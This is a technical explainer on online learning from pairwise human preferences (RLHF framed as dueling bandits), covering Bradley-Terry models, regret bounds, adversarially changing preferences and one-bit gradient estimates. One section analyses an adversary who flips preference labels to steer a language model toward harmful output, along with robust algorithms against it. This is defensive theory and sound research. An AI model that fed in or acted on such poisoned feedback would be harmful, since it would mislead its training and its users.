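# Online learning from pairwise human preferences that change over time: regret bounds and the choice of an adversarial model

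## What does it mean to learn a utility from pairwise comparisons online?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a hand-written reward function. In its best-known use, training large language models, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, a statistical model uses many such choices to score any answer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. They explain that RLHF is used because designers find success hard to define formally, and a system that optimises a badly specified reward tends to find loopholes in it. People can often say which of two answers is better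 even when they cannot write a formula for a good answer.

The simplest theory of RLHF assumes that these judgements reflect one stable set of preferences. But preferences may drift or jump while the system is learning, and guarantees then require an assumption about how they change. Both cases need a model of how people choose and a measure of what the system loses while it learns.

### One round of the loop

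Offline RLHF learns from a fixed dataset of comparisons, and *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that the fitted reward then has no influence on the data. Online RLHF instead collects new comparisons on the system's current outputs while it learns, so the answers people compare in round $t$ depend on their choices in the first $t-1$ rounds.

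*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a round as a series of steps. A prompt arrives at random, such as "Why is the sky blue?" The current policy, a language model that assigns a probability to each possible answer, generates two answers, and a person picks one. The system adds the prompt, both answers and the person's choice to the dataset. It then refits its reward model, which scores answers, to all the comparisons so far, and updates the policy to favour answers that score well. The updated policy answers the next prompt.

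Running this loop is expensive because it needs frequent human labels and repeated updates to a large model, as Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*. Offline data are cheaper, but guarantees for offline methods require a dataset close to what an optimally aligned model would produce. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind system that updated both the reward model and the language model as choices came in. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline RLHF on 200,000. The system also modelled its own uncertainty and used it to direct exploration, so online collection alone does not account for the tenfold reduction in labels.

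### From features to a win probability

To analyse the loop, a theorist needs to say how a person's choice relates to the quality of the two answers. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives first, each option $i$ has a positive latent strength $p_i$, and it beats option $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i=e^{u_i}$, where $u_i$ is the option's utility, turns this into

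$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}=\sigma(u_i-u_j),\qquad \sigma(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ is called the link function here because it turns a utility difference into a probability of winning the comparison. Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, describe a person who perceives each utility with some random error and picks whichever option looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the result is the logistic link. Gaussian errors give the slightly different link used in the Thurstone-Mosteller model.

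Utilities still need some structure, or the learner would have to estimate a separate number for every possible answer. In a linear utility, each option has a known vector $x$ of $d$ features, and the person has an unknown preference parameter $\theta$ of the same length. The utility is the inner product $\langle\theta,x\rangle$, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. For language models, *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing the last layer of a pre-trained model and using the output of the remaining layers as the features. The weights of the removed layer then correspond to $\theta$. In the paper's experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, $d$ was 4,096.

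Two features are enough to see how it works. Let them be accuracy and brevity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and take a person with weights $\theta=(3,1)$, who cares three times as much about accuracy. The careful paragraph about the sky, answer A, has features $(0.9,\,0.2)$. The breezy line, answer B, has $(0.5,\,0.8)$. Then

$$u_A=3(0.9)+1(0.2)=2.9,\qquad u_B=3(0.5)+1(0.8)=2.3,$$

and the person picks A with probability $\sigma(0.6)\approx 0.646$. The same person, asked repeatedly, would choose the worse answer about 35 times in 100.

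### What the comparisons reveal about the weights

The learner has to run this calculation backwards, from choices to weights. Write $x_s$ and $x'_s$ for the two options in round $s$, $z_s=x_s-x'_s$ for the difference between their features, and $y_s=1$ if the first option won, $y_s=0$ if it lost. If $\theta$ is fixed, the standard estimate after $t-1$ rounds is the value that maximises the log-likelihood

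$$L_t(\theta)=\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\Big[y_s\log\sigma(\langle\theta,z_s\rangle)+(1-y_s)\log\big(1-\sigma(\langle\theta,z_s\rangle)\big)\Big].$$

Its gradient is the sum of $(y_s-\sigma(\langle\theta,z_s\rangle))\,z_s$, the feature difference times the gap between the outcome and the current weights' prediction. Suppose the learner starts from $\theta=(0,0)$ and sees A beat B. It had predicted even odds, so the gap is $0.5$. The feature difference is $(0.4,-0.6)$, so a gradient step of size 1 moves the estimate to $(0.2,-0.3)$. The weight on brevity is now negative, although this person likes brevity, because a long, accurate answer happened to beat a short, less accurate one. A single comparison gives information only along its own feature difference, so the learner needs other pairs to separate the effects of the two features. With this comparison alone, the likelihood has no maximum, since it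 keeps rising as the weights grow along $(0.4,-0.6)$. Theorists therefore restrict $\theta$ to a bounded set, add a penalty on large weights, or begin with enough random pairs to cover every direction.

Pairwise comparisons, however many arrive, identify differences in utility but not its level. Adding 10 to the utility of both A and B, for example, leaves the win probability at 0.646. A feature that competing answers always share, such as the difficulty of the prompt, cancels in $z_s$, so its weight is also unidentifiable. The learner therefore cannot tell from these choices whether people are happier overall with the answers to one prompt than with the answers to another. The scale of $\theta$ is identifiable, but only because the logistic link fixes the amount of noise. A person with weights $(6,2)$ and perceptual errors twice as large would make exactly the same choices as the person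 with weights $(3,1)$.

Choices that are nearly certain teach the learner little. In the expressions that Li and colleagues derive, a comparison adds $\sigma'(\langle\theta,z\rangle)\,zz^\top$ to the curvature of the loss, and the curvature determines how precisely the data pin $\theta$ down. The slope $\sigma'(v)=\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$ is largest, at 0.25, when the odds are even, and it shrinks exponentially as the utility gap widens. For a given feature difference $z$:

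| Utility difference | Win probability | Slope of the link | Comparisons worth one at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.229 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 38 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | about 5,500 |

A learner can sometimes learn more from a comparison with uneven odds, because a larger feature difference $z$ also makes $zz^\top$ larger. If the learner can increase $z$ along one direction, the product of the link's slope and $zz^\top$ peaks at a utility difference of about 2.4, where the better option wins roughly 92% of the time. Beyond that point, the slope shrinks faster than $zz^\top$ grows.

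The smallest slope that can occur, over all the pairs the learner might show and all the parameters it must allow for, goes by the name $\kappa$:

$$\kappa=\min_{\theta,\,x,\,x'}\ \sigma'(\langle\theta,\,x-x'\rangle).$$

If features and weights both have length at most 1, utility differences lie between $-2$ and $2$, and $\kappa$ is a harmless 0.105. It deteriorates fast. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, consider utilities between $-5$ and $5$, for which $1/\kappa$ exceeds 22,000. (They and Li and colleagues write $\kappa$ for the inverse of the slope, so that a large value is bad. The smallest slope itself is the meaning that Saha (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, uses, and the one that applies below.)

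Saha's error bounds carry a factor of $1/\kappa$. Li and colleagues reduced it to $\sqrt{1/\kappa}$, which is about 148 instead of 22,000 in the example just given, and thought this factor was unavoidable. Ben Yahmed and colleagues have since removed the unfavourable dependence from the leading term, leaving $1/\kappa$ in a lower-order term. This improvement makes sense because a learner that is doing well mostly compares good answers with other good answers, so the odds are close to even and the relevant slope is near 0.25 rather than its minimum. However, all three results assume that $\theta$ stays fixed.

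### The same problem as a dueling bandit

Besides estimating the utility, the learner has to decide what to show people, and any poor answers it shows while learning count against it. Bandit problems formalise this trade-off. The name comes from slot machines. In each round, a player pulls one of several arms and sees a payout, and must balance trying unfamiliar arms against pulling the one that has paid best. In a dueling bandit, the version for comparisons, the learner picks two options and sees only which one won.

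Online RLHF fits the description closely. The candidate answers are the arms, the pair shown to the person is the duel, and the person's choice is the feedback. In the simplest form, the learner picks $x_t$ and $x'_t$ in each round from a fixed decision set $\mathcal D$ of feature vectors, and the environment returns $y_t=1$ with probability $\sigma(\langle\theta_t,x_t-x'_t\rangle)$. The preference parameter $\theta_t$ can differ from round to round. The learner never observes $\theta_t$ or any utility.

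An ordinary bandit algorithm does badly here, even when $\theta$ is fixed. Saha explains that if the algorithm counts a win for the first option as its reward, it will converge on the pair with the most lopsided odds, which is the best option against the worst. If we add to the example a useless answer C with features $(0.1,0.1)$ and utility 0.4, A beats C about 92% of the time. The algorithm therefore gets a high reward for showing A with C, even though half of the answers people see are C. The best thing the system could do is show A twice, but that gives a win rate of only 50%.

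The measure of loss therefore has to cover both options. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, give the standard form, which averages the shortfalls of the two, although they measure a shortfall in win probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model with bounded utilities, Saha shows, the two measures differ only by constant factors. In terms of utility, and with a parameter that may change, static regret over $T$ rounds is

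$$R_T=\max_{x\in\mathcal D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\langle\theta_t,x\rangle-\frac{\langle\theta_t,x_t\rangle+\langle\theta_t,x'_t\rangle}{2}\right).$$

In a single round with $\theta=(3,1)$, showing A and B gives a regret of $(0+0.6)/2=0.3$, and showing A and C gives 1.25. Showing A against itself gives no regret, but then $z_t=0$ and the choice is a coin toss that gives no information about $\theta$, so the learner has to incur some regret to learn.

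A more lenient definition, weak regret, counts only the regret of the better option in each pair, so comparing A with B would add no regret. Li and colleagues argue for counting both when real users are reading the answers, since both must be good enough for a satisfactory experience. Weak regret does not make the worst case easier, since Bengs and colleagues proved lower bounds for it of the same order as those for average regret.

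Static regret is measured against a benchmark, the single fixed option $x$ that does best over all $T$ rounds in hindsight. While $\theta$ is constant, this is simply the best option. When $\theta$ changes, a learner can beat the benchmark by switching options. For example, if the weights are $(3,1)$ in the first round and $(1,3)$ in the second, B's utility rises to 2.9 and A's falls to 1.5. Over both rounds A would earn 4.4 and B 5.2, so B is the benchmark. A learner that showed A twice in round one and B twice in round two would earn 5.8, so its static regret would be $-0.6$. Low static regret therefore means doing about as well as the best fixed option. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure, with losses in place of utilities, for an environment that may pick a new loss function in every round.

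### What a bound of $d\sqrt T$ promises

Algorithms in this field typically guarantee that regret grows no faster than $d\sqrt T$, up to constants and logarithms. *Dueling in the Dark* (Saha, Theobald and Efroni) gives a bound of this order for linear utilities chosen by an adversary, and presents this setting as a model of RLHF. Under such a bound, the average regret per round is at most about $d/\sqrt T$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows.

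How fast the average falls depends heavily on the number of features, $d$. If we ignore constants and logarithms and take $d=10$, the total after 10,000 rounds is at most 1,000 and the average is at most 0.1. An option that trails the best one by 0.1 would still win 47.5% of its comparisons against it. Dividing the average by ten takes a hundred times as many comparisons, so after a million rounds it is at most 0.01. The bound limits only the total, so over 10,000 rounds a learner could lose 0.1 in every round, or lose 1 in each of the first 1,000 rounds and nothing after that.

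With the 4,096 features of the Llama experiment, the average falls to 1 only after about 17 million comparisons, and to 0.1 after 1.7 billion. After about 64,000 rounds, the number of prompts in the dataset that Li and colleagues used, the formula allows an average loss of 16 per round, more than the whole range of utilities in most set-ups. A learner may actually lose far less than a worst-case bound allows, and real preferences may depend on only a few directions among the 4,096. Still, at that scale the guarantee describes how regret grows but gives no useful upper limit on it. Better analysis cannot remove the growth in general, because Bengs and colleagues showed that when every feature may range between $-1$ and $1$, no algorithm can guarantee regret of less than order $d\sqrt T$, even with a fixed parameter.

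### What the abstraction drops

Practical reward models are neural networks, often with a small linear head that turns the final hidden state into a score, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. If training adjusts only that head, a linear utility describes the reward model accurately. If training also adjusts the layers underneath, the features change during learning, and the theory's assumption of a fixed $x$ no longer holds. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) argues that linear rewards may be impractical in many real applications and uses non-linear ones instead. It is hard to tell from experiments how much the linear form reduces accuracy. Li and colleagues' reward model agreed with about 70% of held-out human choices after 6,400 selected comparisons, but under the Bradley-Terry model even the true $\theta$ would predict only 70% of choices between answers whose utilities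 differ by 0.85.

The regret formula also has no place for the penalty that keeps a model close to where it started. In RLHF as Bose and colleagues define it, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward (the utility of the answer), $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the pre-trained reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. This changes what counts as optimal. If the reference model finds A and B equally likely and these are the only two answers, then with $\beta=1$ the best policy gives A with probability 0.646 and B otherwise. With $\beta=0.1$ it gives A 99.8% of the time. Static regret would charge the first of these policies about 0.21 in every round, for doing exactly what its designers asked.

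The third omission is the prompt, at least while the decision set is fixed. An answer about the sky is not available when the next user asks for a recipe, so $\mathcal D$ cannot be a set of answers. Contextual versions of the problem let the options change with the prompt and compare the learner with the best option in each round. Alternatively, $\mathcal D$ can stay fixed if its elements are settings that apply to every prompt. Lu and colleagues suggest a decoding parameter or the weights in a mixture of rewards. One can also describe each policy by the average features of its answers across all prompts, which keeps the utility linear in $\theta$. The feedback then no longer matches the model exactly, because people compare two answers to one prompt, and the average of $\sigma$ over many prompts is not $\sigma$ of the average difference.

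## Why let an adversary choose the preferences?

The regret formula above allows a different preference parameter $\theta_t$ in every round, but it does not specify how the sequence $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ is generated. A theorist could assume that $\theta_t$ drifts slowly, that it jumps a few times, or that each $\theta_t$ is drawn independently from some fixed distribution. In the adversarial model, an imaginary opponent, the adversary, may instead choose any sequence, and a theorem about the learner must hold for every such choice.

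### A new parameter in every round

"Adversarial" here means worst case and need not mean malice. A regret bound $B(T)$ in this model is a statement of the form

$$\max_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T\in\Theta}\ \mathbb E[R_T]\ \le\ B(T),$$

where $\Theta$ is a bounded set of allowed parameters and the expectation covers the randomness in the learner's choices and in people's answers. If the inequality holds for the worst sequence, it also holds for sequences that arise innocently, because one person changes their mind, a fashion passes, or a different person turns up in each round.

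The adversary has less freedom than the name suggests. In every round, utility is still linear in the known features, and the person still chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with the same amount of noise. The preference weights may change between rounds, but each choice honestly reflects the weights of its own round. Many results also assume an oblivious adversary, which fixes the whole sequence before the learner starts. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) need this assumption for their proof in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, because the best option in hindsight must not depend on what the learner did. An adaptive adversary could respond to the answers people have seen, which makes "the best option in hindsight" much harder to interpret.

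The same paper gives the most direct argument for the model, which is that preferences "might vary significantly and unpredictably over time". Its examples are film recommendations, where tastes follow daily and hourly viewing trends, and web search, where a site's relevance can change without warning. Its adversary is even freer than the one above, since it picks a whole table of win probabilities that need not be consistent with any utility. Lu and colleagues add that preference optimisation increasingly runs online, while users and tasks change. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists several sources of labels, including annotators, domain experts, reward models and automated tools, which can differ systematically. If each label comes from whichever source is available, $\theta_t$ changes between rounds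 even if nobody's preferences do.

In the abstract of *Dueling in the Dark*, Saha and colleagues object that "existing algorithms often lack performance guarantees or are limited to small-scale problems", the latter because some of their steps are computationally intractable. The abstract does not mention changing preferences. The paper uses mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent that makes one update per round with little computation. The standard analysis of such methods never required a stable objective, so it seems that the paper uses an adversarial model as much because the technique allows it as because of any view about human preferences.

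A guarantee on static regret also has a practical advantage, because it requires no estimate of how fast $\theta_t$ moves. A learner designed for drifting preferences has to decide how fast to discount old comparisons, and the right rate depends on that speed, which nobody observes.

### The best compromise over time

What the guarantee is worth depends on the benchmark. Because utility is linear, the total utility of a fixed option $x$ is

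$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle\theta_t,x\rangle=\Big\langle\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t,\ x\Big\rangle=T\,\langle\bar\theta,x\rangle,$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average of all the parameters. The benchmark is therefore the option that would suit an imaginary person with the average weights, and the order of the rounds makes no difference to it.

Static regret compares the learner with the single option that has the highest total utility over all rounds, which may not be the best option in any one round. Suppose the earlier example, with weights $(3,1)$ in round one and $(1,3)$ in round two, also includes an answer D with accuracy 0.75 and brevity 0.6. D's utility is 2.85 in round one, just behind A's 2.9, and 2.55 in round two, behind B's 2.9. D still has the highest total, 5.4 against 5.2 for B and 4.4 for A, so static regret compares the learner with D, a compromise that ranks first in neither round.

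The best fixed option can be a weak benchmark, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the system chooses only a tone, from $x=-1$ (formal) to $x=+1$ (chatty), and that $\theta_t=+1$ in 60% of rounds and $\theta_t=-1$ in the rest. The average parameter is $0.6-0.4=0.2$, so the best fixed option is $x=+1$. It earns 1 in 60% of rounds and $-1$ in the other 40%, for an average of 0.2. A system that knew each $\theta_t$ in advance would match the tone every time and earn an average of 1.

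Over 10,000 rounds, the fixed option earns 2,000 and the tracker earns 10,000. A static regret of at most 100 guarantees that a learner earns at least 1,900, but it doesn't guarantee any of the additional 8,000 that the tracker earns. If the rounds were split evenly between the two tastes, every fixed option would earn zero, and the learner could match the best fixed option by always using a neutral tone.

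The average also depends on how strong each preference is. Let $\theta_t$ be $+1$ in 60% of rounds and $-2$ in 40%. Now $\bar\theta=-0.2$ and the formal tone is the best fixed option, although most rounds favour the chatty one. A system that always compared the two extremes would get this wrong, since the chatty tone would win

$$0.6\,\sigma(2)+0.4\,\sigma(-4)\approx 0.536$$

of the time. The logistic curve flattens out, so doubling an already strong preference adds few extra wins. Between nearby options the curve is almost straight, and wins track average utility much better. With tones $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, the more formal one wins 51% of the time, which is the right verdict.

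Because the model fixes the noise, a "strong" preference, meaning a large $\theta_t$, is one that someone chooses by consistently. If the rounds come from different people, the compromise gives more weight to decisive people than to hesitant ones, whether or not they care more about the outcome.

### One true preference, some false labels

Other work on "adversarial" feedback keeps $\theta$ fixed and lets an opponent, often a malicious one, tamper with the labels. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) consider someone who deliberately submits misleading preferences to steer a language model towards harmful output. In their model, the learner shows two options each round and a person chooses honestly between them. The adversary sees the pair and the choice, then decides whether to flip the label. It can flip at most $C$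 labels in $T$ rounds, and regret is always measured using the true $\theta$.

Their algorithm, RCDB, fits $\theta$ by maximum likelihood but gives each comparison a weight,

$$w_s=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\alpha}{\lVert z_s\rVert_{\Sigma_s^{-1}}}\right\}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma_s$ summarises the feature differences seen so far, and the norm in the denominator is large when $z_s$ points in a direction about which the learner has little data. A single label can swing the estimate a long way in such a direction, so a false one would do the most damage there, and the weight limits it. In the analysis, $C$ false labels add an error of at most about $\alpha C$. Setting $\alpha$ in proportion to $\sqrt d/C$ keeps this error no larger than the ordinary statistical error. The resulting regret is of order

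$$\frac{d\sqrt T}{\kappa}+\frac{dC}{\kappa},$$

up to logarithms, where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the link function. Di and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same order for general link functions. For the logistic link, a refined version removes $1/\kappa$ from the $\sqrt T$ term but not from the $C$ term, because the adversary can save its flips for lopsided comparisons, where the slope is close to $\kappa$.

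The algorithm needs a guess $\bar C$ at the number of false labels. If the true number is at or below the guess, the bound holds with $\bar C$ in place of $C$. If it is above, the algorithm guarantees nothing better than regret proportional to $T$. A guess of $\sqrt T$ does not change the order of the bound, and it protects against up to 100 false labels in 10,000 rounds or 1,000 in a million. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) extends the approach to labels that arrive late and to features that become visible only after the choice, such as the temperature of a delivered meal. False labels still contribute $dC$ to the regret bound.

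A learner that sees only comparisons cannot distinguish a false label from a changed preference. In the tone example, flipping every label in a round with $\theta=+1$ produces the win probabilities of a round with $\theta=-1$, because $1-\sigma(v)=\sigma(-v)$. The learner would see the same data whether 40% of the labels were false or 40% of the readers had the opposite taste. The chatty tone is right in every round and earns 1 if those labels were false, but it earns 0.2 if they reflected real preferences.

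The chatty tone is best under both readings, but with more features the best choice can depend on the reading. Suppose the weights are $(3,1)$ in 60% of rounds and appear to be $(1,3)$ in the rest. An adversary that sees each honest choice and can flip any number of labels could create this appearance by turning just enough wins into losses. If the minority labels are corrupt, the right answer is A, with utility 2.9. If they are genuine, the average weights are $(2.2,\,1.8)$, and D comes first with 2.73, ahead of B with 2.54 and A with 2.34. The theorist has to decide in advance whether to treat the minority labels as corrupt or genuine, and that decision determines what the system should show.

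### Errors that never stop

Bounds for corrupted labels are informative only while $C$ is small compared with $T$. Per round, corruption adds about $dC/T$ to the $d/\sqrt T$ from learning. For $d=10$, ignoring constants, logarithms and $\kappa$:

| Rounds | Learning, per round | Corruption, if 100 labels in total are false | Corruption, if 1% of labels are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
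| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

In the last column, more data stops helping. At a corruption rate of 10%, the corruption term would be 1 per round. Utilities can differ by at most 2 when features and weights have length at most 1, so such a bound rules out very little.

A cleverer algorithm would not remove the problem. In the tone example, suppose that $\theta$ is either $+0.02$ in every round or $-0.02$ in every round. In the first case, the chatty extreme beats the formal one with probability $\sigma(0.04)\approx0.51$. An adversary can lower this to 0.5 by turning a win into a loss in about one round in a hundred. It can do the same to the formal extreme in the second case, and pairs that are closer together need fewer flips. The learner then sees only fair coin tosses in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart. Whatever tones it shows, its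 average regrets in the two cases add up to 0.04 per round, so at least one of them is 0.02 or more, however long it runs.

Under the adversarial model, an algorithm can guarantee vanishing average regret when 40% of rounds go against the majority, but only because those rounds count as genuine preferences, which lowers the benchmark from 1 to 0.2.

Ordinary people may be easier to learn from than an adversary. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) starts from behavioural evidence that people make fewer errors as they learn their own preferences. In its model, an error $c_t$ is added to the utility difference, so the first option wins with probability $\sigma(u-u'+c_t)$. The size of the error is at most a constant times $t^{\rho-1}$, for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. An adversary who chooses these errors is much weaker than one who flips labels, because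 a small $c_t$ changes the probability only slightly.

Even so, they proved that regret must be at least of order $d\max\{\sqrt T,\,T^\rho\}$, including when utilities are linear and the learner knows $\rho$. With $\rho=0.75$, errors shrink to a tenth of their initial size by round 10,000, but the lower bound is about $1{,}000\,d$, ten times its value with error-free feedback. The proof uses errors that cancel the effect of each feature's weight, so the learner can't tell whether people like or dislike that feature. At $\rho=1$ the errors never shrink, and regret is proportional to $T$.

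Having several sources of labels does not solve the problem either. In the model of Shi and colleagues, $M$ sources each compare the system's output with a fixed reference policy's in each of $K$ episodes. Each source's win probabilities may deviate from an ideal judge's by at most $\omega$ in total. The best achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$. Over 10,000 episodes, going from one source to 25 reduces the first term from 100 to 20, but if $\omega=100$ the total stays at least of order 100. Shi and colleagues also constructed a case in which an algorithm that pools all labels as if they were unbiased has regret of order $\omega\sqrt K$, up to the maximum of $K$. Here $\omega\sqrt K$ is 10,000, which equals $K$, so the learner may never improve.

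They state that average regret is guaranteed to vanish only if the budget $\omega$ grows more slowly than the number of episodes $K$. This condition fits their own examples poorly. Annotators who disagree about how long an answer should be or what counts as harmless, for instance, tend to keep disagreeing. If a source's win probabilities are off by 0.05 in every episode, it uses up a budget of 500 in 10,000 episodes and 5,000 in 100,000, so the bound on average regret never falls below the order of 0.05. A budget therefore suits occasional mistakes or sabotage better than lasting differences in what people want.

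### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Cheng and colleagues write that assuming fully adversarial feedback from an ordinary person "seems over-pessimistic at the first glance". They were discussing corrupted feedback, but the same complaint applies to an adversary who picks every $\theta_t$. A person's tastes may depend on the time of day, or drift so slowly that last week's comparisons are still informative. Under a model that allows any sequence, the learner has no guarantee of benefiting from such patterns.

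Yet for linear utilities, letting an adversary choose the parameters barely changes how fast regret grows. *Dueling in the Dark* gives an upper bound of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, for this case, which matches the order of the lower bound for a fixed parameter. A similar result holds for regret measured in Borda scores, where an option's score is its probability of beating a random opponent. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) proves that this regret must grow like $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case even when preferences are fixed, and gives an algorithm with the same growth when an adversary chooses them. In both settings, regret is measured against a fixed benchmark, which is weaker when preferences change, and this offsets some of the difficulty.

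Assuming an adversary can lead to unnecessary regret on easy problems. If preferences are fixed and one option is clearly the best, regret can grow as slowly as $\log T$. Between 10,000 and a million rounds, $\log T$ rises by half while $\sqrt T$ rises tenfold. A learner built only for the worst case might not achieve this slower growth, but Saha and Gaillard (2022) found an algorithm that performs optimally for both fixed and adversarial preferences. The algorithm chooses from a finite list of $K$ options, so the result does not automatically carry over to linear utilities with many features.

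*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha et al.) also covers a middle case, in which preferences can change arbitrarily as long as one option's running average Borda score stays ahead of every other's by a margin $\Delta$. Regret is then of order $K/\Delta^2$, up to logarithmic factors, no matter how much preferences vary between rounds.

These replies don't fully answer the objection, because robustness can increase regret when there are no errors. Cheng and colleagues showed how this tradeoff depends on the learning rate of their algorithm, which assumes strongly concave utilities. One learning rate tolerates total errors of up to about $T^{0.75}$. A slower one tolerates up to about $T^{0.9}$, but its regret is at least of order $T^{0.8}$ on some problems with no errors. Over 10,000 rounds, $T^{0.8}$ is about 1,600, compared with 100 for $\sqrt T$.

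### Is a compromise the right target?

In the tone example, a system with zero static regret can keep giving 40% of readers the tone they dislike indefinitely. It seems odd to call that success when a system that tracked preferences perfectly would give every reader the tone they like.

If the changes are unpredictable, though, no learner can match the tracker. Let each $\theta_t$ be an independent draw, $+1$ with probability 0.6 and $-1$ with probability 0.4. The learner must choose its tone before the draw, so any tone $x$ earns $0.2x$ on average, which is at most 0.2. Every learner therefore falls short of the tracker by at least 0.8 per round on average, and regret against the tracker must grow in proportion to $T$. *Dueling Convex Optimization*, by Saha, Koren and Mansour, proves a related impossibility result for finding a near-optimal point of a convex function from comparisons when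 the function may change over time, and then considers only fixed functions. Learners can still meet the standard of the best fixed option when preferences change arbitrarily.

This defence is weaker when the changes have a pattern. Suppose $\theta_t=+1$ for the first 6,000 rounds and $-1$ for the last 4,000. The best fixed option is still $x=+1$, although every reader in the last 4,000 rounds wants a formal tone. Two standard learners, both with static regret of order $\sqrt T$, get very different totals here. For simplicity, assume that both see $\theta_t$ itself after each round, start at $x=0$ and use a step size of 0.02. Follow-the-regularised-leader bases its choice on the sum of all past parameters. That sum is still 2,000 at the end, so the learner never switches to a formal tone, and it earns about 1,975. Online gradient descent takes a small step from its current position in the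 direction of the latest parameter. It moves from $+1$ to $-1$ within 100 rounds of the change and earns almost 9,900.

Both learners do at least about as well as the benchmark's 2,000, so a static regret bound does not distinguish them. Adaptive regret does, because it compares the learner on every stretch of consecutive rounds with the best fixed option for that stretch. Over the last 4,000 rounds, the first learner falls 8,000 short of that option. Lu and colleagues proved that a version of gradient descent that uses only comparisons has adaptive regret that grows more slowly than $T$, even without information about when or how often preferences change. When changes are rare or gradual, a designer can therefore ask for more than a compromise over the whole history. If the system can observe what the change depends on, such as whether the reader is a child or an engineer, it can include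 that information in the features and choose a tone for each.

None of this helps if the 40% are different people from the other 60% and the system cannot tell the two groups apart. Summing utilities over rounds lets gains for the majority outweigh losses for the minority, and a designer may not accept this. Shi and colleagues point to work that treats people's preferences as several valid objectives, including methods that aim to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. In the tone example, such a method would choose the neutral tone, which gives every reader a utility of zero, and its static regret would grow by 0.2 each round.

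## How can one comparison reveal which way to move?

The gradient-descent learner described above saw $\theta_t$ after every round, but a real learner sees only which of two options won. The gradient of the utility $\langle\theta_t,w\rangle$ with respect to the option $w$ is $\theta_t$, so the learner has to estimate $\theta_t$ from that one bit. In *Dueling in the Dark*, Saha and colleagues call this the main challenge of their setting. Maximum likelihood pools comparisons from many rounds and assumes that they share one $\theta$, so it does not work if an adversary can replace $\theta_t$ after each round. The learner then needs an estimate that uses only the current comparison.

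### A random direction and one bit

The standard method works for options that the learner can adjust by small amounts, such as the weights in a mixture of rewards. Let $w$ be the current setting, a point in $d$ dimensions. In each round the learner takes four steps:

1. It draws a random direction $U$, a vector of length 1 with every direction equally likely.
2. It shows the person $w^+=w+\delta U$ and $w^-=w-\delta U$, where $\delta$ is a small distance.
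3. It records $o=+1$ if $w^+$ wins and $o=-1$ if $w^-$ wins.
4. It computes the estimate
$$\hat g=\frac{d}{2\gamma\delta}\,o\,U.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the slope of the bit's mean as a function of the utility difference, evaluated at zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a utility difference of $v$ gives the bit a mean of $\sigma(v)-\sigma(-v)=\tanh(v/2)$. The slope at zero is $\gamma=1/2$, so the estimate is $(d/\delta)\,oU$.

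To see why this works, note that the two options differ in utility by $2\delta\langle\theta_t,U\rangle$. For a given direction, the mean of the bit is therefore $\tanh(\delta\langle\theta_t,U\rangle)$, which is close to $\delta\langle\theta_t,U\rangle$ when $\delta$ is small. Multiplying by $(d/\delta)U$ gives

$$\mathbb E[\hat g\mid U]\approx d\,\langle\theta_t,U\rangle\,U,$$

which is $d$ times the projection of $\theta_t$ onto the line through $U$. Averaged over all directions, projection onto a random line leaves $1/d$ of a vector, because $\mathbb E[UU^\top]=I/d$. The factor $d$ restores the full length, and the mean of the estimate is approximately $\theta_t$.

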